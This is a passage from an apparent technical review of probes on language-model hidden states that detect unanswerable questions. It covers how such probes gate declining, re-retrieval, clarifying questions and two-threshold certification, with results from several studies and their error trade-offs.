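Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether writing out reasoning closes the gap between detecting that a question is unanswerable and saying so. They gave five reasoning models flawed maths problems from SUM and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the token limit.

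Probes on the models' internal activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reached the token limit, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. The models were also less confident in "I don't know" in failed cases than in successful ones. The researchers conclude that the decision is biased towards answering.

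Both tests may overstate what the models recognised. The reasoning often contains phrases such as "the problem lacks sufficient information", so a probe could detect what the model had already written. Interrupting a model several times also gives it more chances to answer "I don't know". Counting how often it gives that answer at the same points in answerable problems would show whether these abstentions reflect recognition. In these problems, as in Du and Hu's, the flaw is in the problem itself, and a reasoning model might respond differently when a passage is missing from the context.

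On SelfAware, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B has a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. This gap is weaker evidence because the wording of SelfAware's questions gives away much of the label. Abstention is also harder to define without a passage. For example, a reply that sets out both sides of whether people invented or discovered mathematics may count as an answer, even though it acknowledges that the question is open.

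## Using the score to decide whether to answer

A gate is a rule that uses the probe's score to decide what a system does with a question. After the model processes the passage and question, the system computes the score from the hidden state at the last prompt token. If the probe classifies the question as answerable, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the system can decline, search again or ask the user for more information.

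The gate adds only the probe's single dot product to the computation, and the model doesn't have to generate a reply when the system declines. Like any probe, the gate needs access to the model's hidden states.

### What to do with a flagged question

The simplest response to a flagged question is to decline to answer. Kamiński and colleagues replace the model's reply with a fixed sentence. *You Only Pass Once* also lets the model itself abstain, so the system declines if the gate flags the question or the reply contains "unanswerable".

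When a probe wrongly flags a question as unanswerable, searching again does less harm than declining, because the user waits a little longer but can still get an answer. *Probing-RAG* (2024) applies small neural networks to Gemma-2B's hidden states while the model writes an answer, and uses their output to determine whether to fetch more documents. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of search agents, lists CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR as other methods that use internal states this way.

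A single score for the whole context can't show which fact is missing, and a model can be confident from partial evidence. *HALT* (2026) therefore uses a separate verifier to check whether the documents support each step of a question. For the Namibia question, such a verifier could find that the documents name the first president but not the successor.

More searching also makes the context longer, which can make the probe less accurate. Huq and colleagues trained probes on prompts with five documents and tested them on prompts with twenty. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.808 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 0.838 to 0.675 on Llama-3.2-3B. Training on twenty documents raised accuracy only to 0.821 and 0.717, respectively.

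More documents don't always improve the answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) estimates the benefit of retrieved passages from the model's hidden states with and without them, before the model writes anything. This takes two forward passes, and the method also trains additions to the model's weights, so the model is not frozen.

A gate can also choose between prompts. Wagner tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 240 CREPE questions, half of them with false premises. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly disputed a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When that instruction was used only on the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, the model disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. With the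 same number of questions chosen at random, the rates were 26% and 20%.

The probe therefore made the model more selective, and three quarters of the model's challenges were aimed at false premises. But only about a quarter of the questions in CREPE's full test set have false premises, and at that rate only half of the challenges would be aimed at them.

### How many flags are right

The same arithmetic applies to any gate. Suppose a gate flags 85% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones. These are the results for 1,000 questions:

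| | 10% unanswerable | 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions flagged | 85 of 100 | 425 of 500 |
| Answerable questions flagged | 135 of 900 | 75 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 85% |
| Unanswerable share of the questions passed | 1.9% | 15% |

When 10% of questions are unanswerable, the gate stops 85 unsupported answers and blocks 135 questions that the passage answers. If the system declines every flagged question, the gate is worth using only if an unsupported answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a blocked question. When half of the questions are unanswerable, the break-even ratio is 0.18.

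A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more unanswerable questions. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 2% of answerable questions would catch 51% of unanswerable ones. If 10% of all questions were unanswerable, 74% of flags would be correct.

High accuracy can hide this problem. Huq and colleagues applied their probes, without retraining, to RAGTruth, a set of naturally occurring retrieval examples. Accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92 in four models, but macro-averaged F1 was only 0.63 to 0.65. Those figures imply an F1 of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for the rarer class.

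### Declining single questions

Kamiński and colleagues tested a gate on 2,368 questions, half of them unanswerable, from two maths datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. They trained each probe on the other kinds of question and kept its threshold at a probability of 0.5. A system behaved correctly if it declined an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one:

| Model | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with gate | Abstain prompt |
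|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.636 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.663 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

The gate improved on the plain prompt in every model, but adding one line to the prompt worked better. The gates on Granite and Ministral scored barely above 0.5, the score for declining every question. On Qwen, the gated system declined 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones.

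The main cause was the shift in scores between datasets described earlier, which made a single threshold flag too many questions in some datasets and too few in others. Even the best shared thresholds tested gave 0.603 for Qwen and 0.549 for Granite, still below the abstain prompt. A separate threshold for each dataset might do better.

*You Only Pass Once* shows what a gate can add when its direction and threshold come from the same dataset as the test questions. Here the gate supplements an abstain prompt instead of replacing it. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly or rightly declined, and the "perfect gate" declines exactly the unanswerable questions:

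| Dataset | 1.5B: prompt | 1.5B: with gate | 1.5B: perfect gate | 7B: prompt | 7B: with gate | 7B: perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.591 | 0.639 | 0.930 | 0.826 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| RepLiQA | 0.439 | 0.754 | 0.786 | 0.622 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| MuSiQue, shorter version | 0.560 | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| MuSiQue, full version | 0.410 | 0.462 | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.536 |

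The gate helped the smaller model on every dataset, but it helped the larger model only on RepLiQA, where it achieved most of the possible gain. Because these test sets are balanced, even a perfect gate can score at most $(1 + a)/2$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on answerable questions. This limits the possible gains on MuSiQue.

Huq and colleagues report a false-answer rate, the share of items with insufficient or conflicting documents that a method treats as answerable. Their probes had rates of 0.06 to 0.14. In the three models where they compared this with the average of four prompts, the probe's rate was much lower:

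| Model | Prompts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.06 |

A low false-answer rate alone doesn't make a good gate, since a gate that blocks everything has a rate of zero.

Selective prediction keeps only the probe's most confident decisions. Across 12 models, average accuracy was 0.888 on the most confident 80% of items and 0.943 on the most confident half. The false-answer rate fell from 0.046 to 0.013. This is useful if a person or a slower system can handle the remaining questions, which at 50% coverage are half of the total. The accuracy is for the probe's three labels, so it doesn't measure how often the model's answers are correct.

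### Asking the user

A gate can also control when a model asks for help. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a probe to estimate whether a model will reach the right answer, and when the score is low, the model asks a teacher a question.

Kamiński and colleagues tested a gate of this kind on their 423 conversations, with probes trained on other conversations from the same set. When the gate flagged a turn, an instruction told the model to ask one clarifying question. A simulated user then replied with one of the requirements not yet revealed. A language model chose which requirement answered the question, but the user sent it word for word, so no other information could leak. The table shows how often each model completed the task by the end:

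| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap of the user's turns before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate using the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
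| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

Between 74% and 88% of the probe gate's flags were correct, compared with 55% to 58% of random flags, and the gate caught 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns. But it significantly improved results over plain conversation only for Granite and Gemma, significantly worsened them for Qwen, and never beat the recap, which needs no probe.

Better detection would not have helped much, since even the gate with true labels gained at most 0.08 over the probe. One reason is that the user eventually revealed everything, so the model could correct an early answer. In the muffin problem, for example, the probe misclassified the third turn and Qwen answered too early, but Qwen corrected its answer once the user mentioned the donation.

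The gate reduced the share of conversations with a premature answer from 92–99% to 23–69%. Success at the end of the conversation doesn't measure this benefit, which matters because a real user might have acted on the first answer.

In 62% to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining requirements could answer. A gate that kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal did better than the true-label gate in every model, although a real system could not know when to stop. The cost-based threshold described earlier didn't help overall, and on Gemma it lowered success from 0.584 to 0.407. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying their gates as a safeguard because simple prompts do as well or better.

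### Improving the answer and reading the score in one pass

Some systems change hidden states to improve answers, which can interfere with a probe that reads those states. The editing network in *You Only Pass Once* adds an input-dependent vector at three middle layers. On αNLI, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 51%, about chance, to 73%.

The same edit makes the answerability score less reliable. On HellaSwag, the direction's AUROC fell from 0.919 on unedited hidden states to 0.836 on edited ones. Running the model with the edit to generate the answer, and again without it to compute the score, avoids the problem but doubles the computation.

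The researchers instead trained a small network $M$ to recover the unedited hidden state from the edited one:

$$\min_M\ \text{mean}\,\lVert M(h_{\text{edited}}) - h_{\text{unedited}} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{score} = d \cdot M(h_{\text{edited}})$$

Here $d$ is the original direction. Training $M$ requires one extra pass per example but no answerability labels, so $M$ learns to undo the edit, not to detect whether the passage answers the question. On HellaSwag, $M$ raised the AUROC to 0.888, recovering 63% of the loss. The loss was smaller in larger models, at 0.031 for the 3B model and 0.016 for the 7B model.

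On the benchmark with four versions of each item, these were the shares that the 1.5B model answered correctly or rightly declined:

| System | αNLI | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Edit only | 0.590 | 0.502 |
| Gate only | 0.560 | 0.602 |
| Edit and gate, no repair | 0.698 | 0.580 |
| Edit and gate, with repair | 0.753 | 0.606 |
| Edit and gate, two passes | 0.753 | 0.598 |

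With the repair, one pass worked as well as two. The researchers trained the edit on αNLI, and it added almost nothing on HellaSwag, where the gate alone was enough. These unanswerable items were easy to detect because their contexts were unrelated text. On SQuAD 2.0, where people labelled the questions, the edit lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.782 and the repair raised it to 0.811.

Editing can also make a gate more necessary. When the researchers trained editing methods on answerable questions from the four passage datasets, the models got better at answering but largely stopped abstaining on their own. With the repaired gate added, the edited models scored better overall than the original model in 31 of 36 combinations of model size, editing method and dataset. All five exceptions were on the full version of MuSiQue, where the original model earned most of its score by declining to answer.

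### Separate limits for two kinds of error

A system that checks only whether a question is answerable will still answer some questions that the model gets wrong. Wagner therefore uses two thresholds, and the system answers only if both the answerability score and the model's confidence in its reply are high enough. The model has to write a reply before its confidence can be measured, so the confidence check doesn't save the computation of generating one.

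Each kind of error has its own limit. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions, and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Within those limits, it should give as many of the model's correct answers as possible. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the answerability probe and choose both thresholds on one part of the data.
2. Fix the thresholds and count each kind of error on a second part.
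3. Calculate an upper bound for each error rate, and certify the system only if both bounds are within their limits.
4. Measure on a third part how many correct answers the system still gives.

The bounds account for small sample sizes. If the system answers none of $n$ unanswerable questions, the 95% upper bound on the true rate at which it answers such questions is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. With 41 questions this is 0.07, below the limit of 0.15. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided future questions resemble the sample.

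On SelfAware, the two-threshold system for Llama 3.1 8B met both limits and kept 75% of the model's correct answers. A single threshold on confidence kept only 31%. Because wrong answers and unanswerable questions get similar confidence scores, that threshold had to be high enough to block many correct answers too. A learned combination of both signals did slightly better, at 81%, but it doesn't give each kind of error its own threshold.

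These percentages come from only 16 correctly answered test questions, so they correspond to 12, 5 and 13 answers. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, the two-threshold system met its limits in 68 of them, and on average it gave 59% of the correct answers. With the three smaller models, it met its limits in only 18 to 32 of the divisions.

Answerability is also easy to predict on SelfAware, because a question's wording largely reveals its label. On CREPE, which is harder, Wagner limited only the share of false-premise questions that the system answered, again to 15%. The gate met this limit in four of the five models, but those four systems answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test set.
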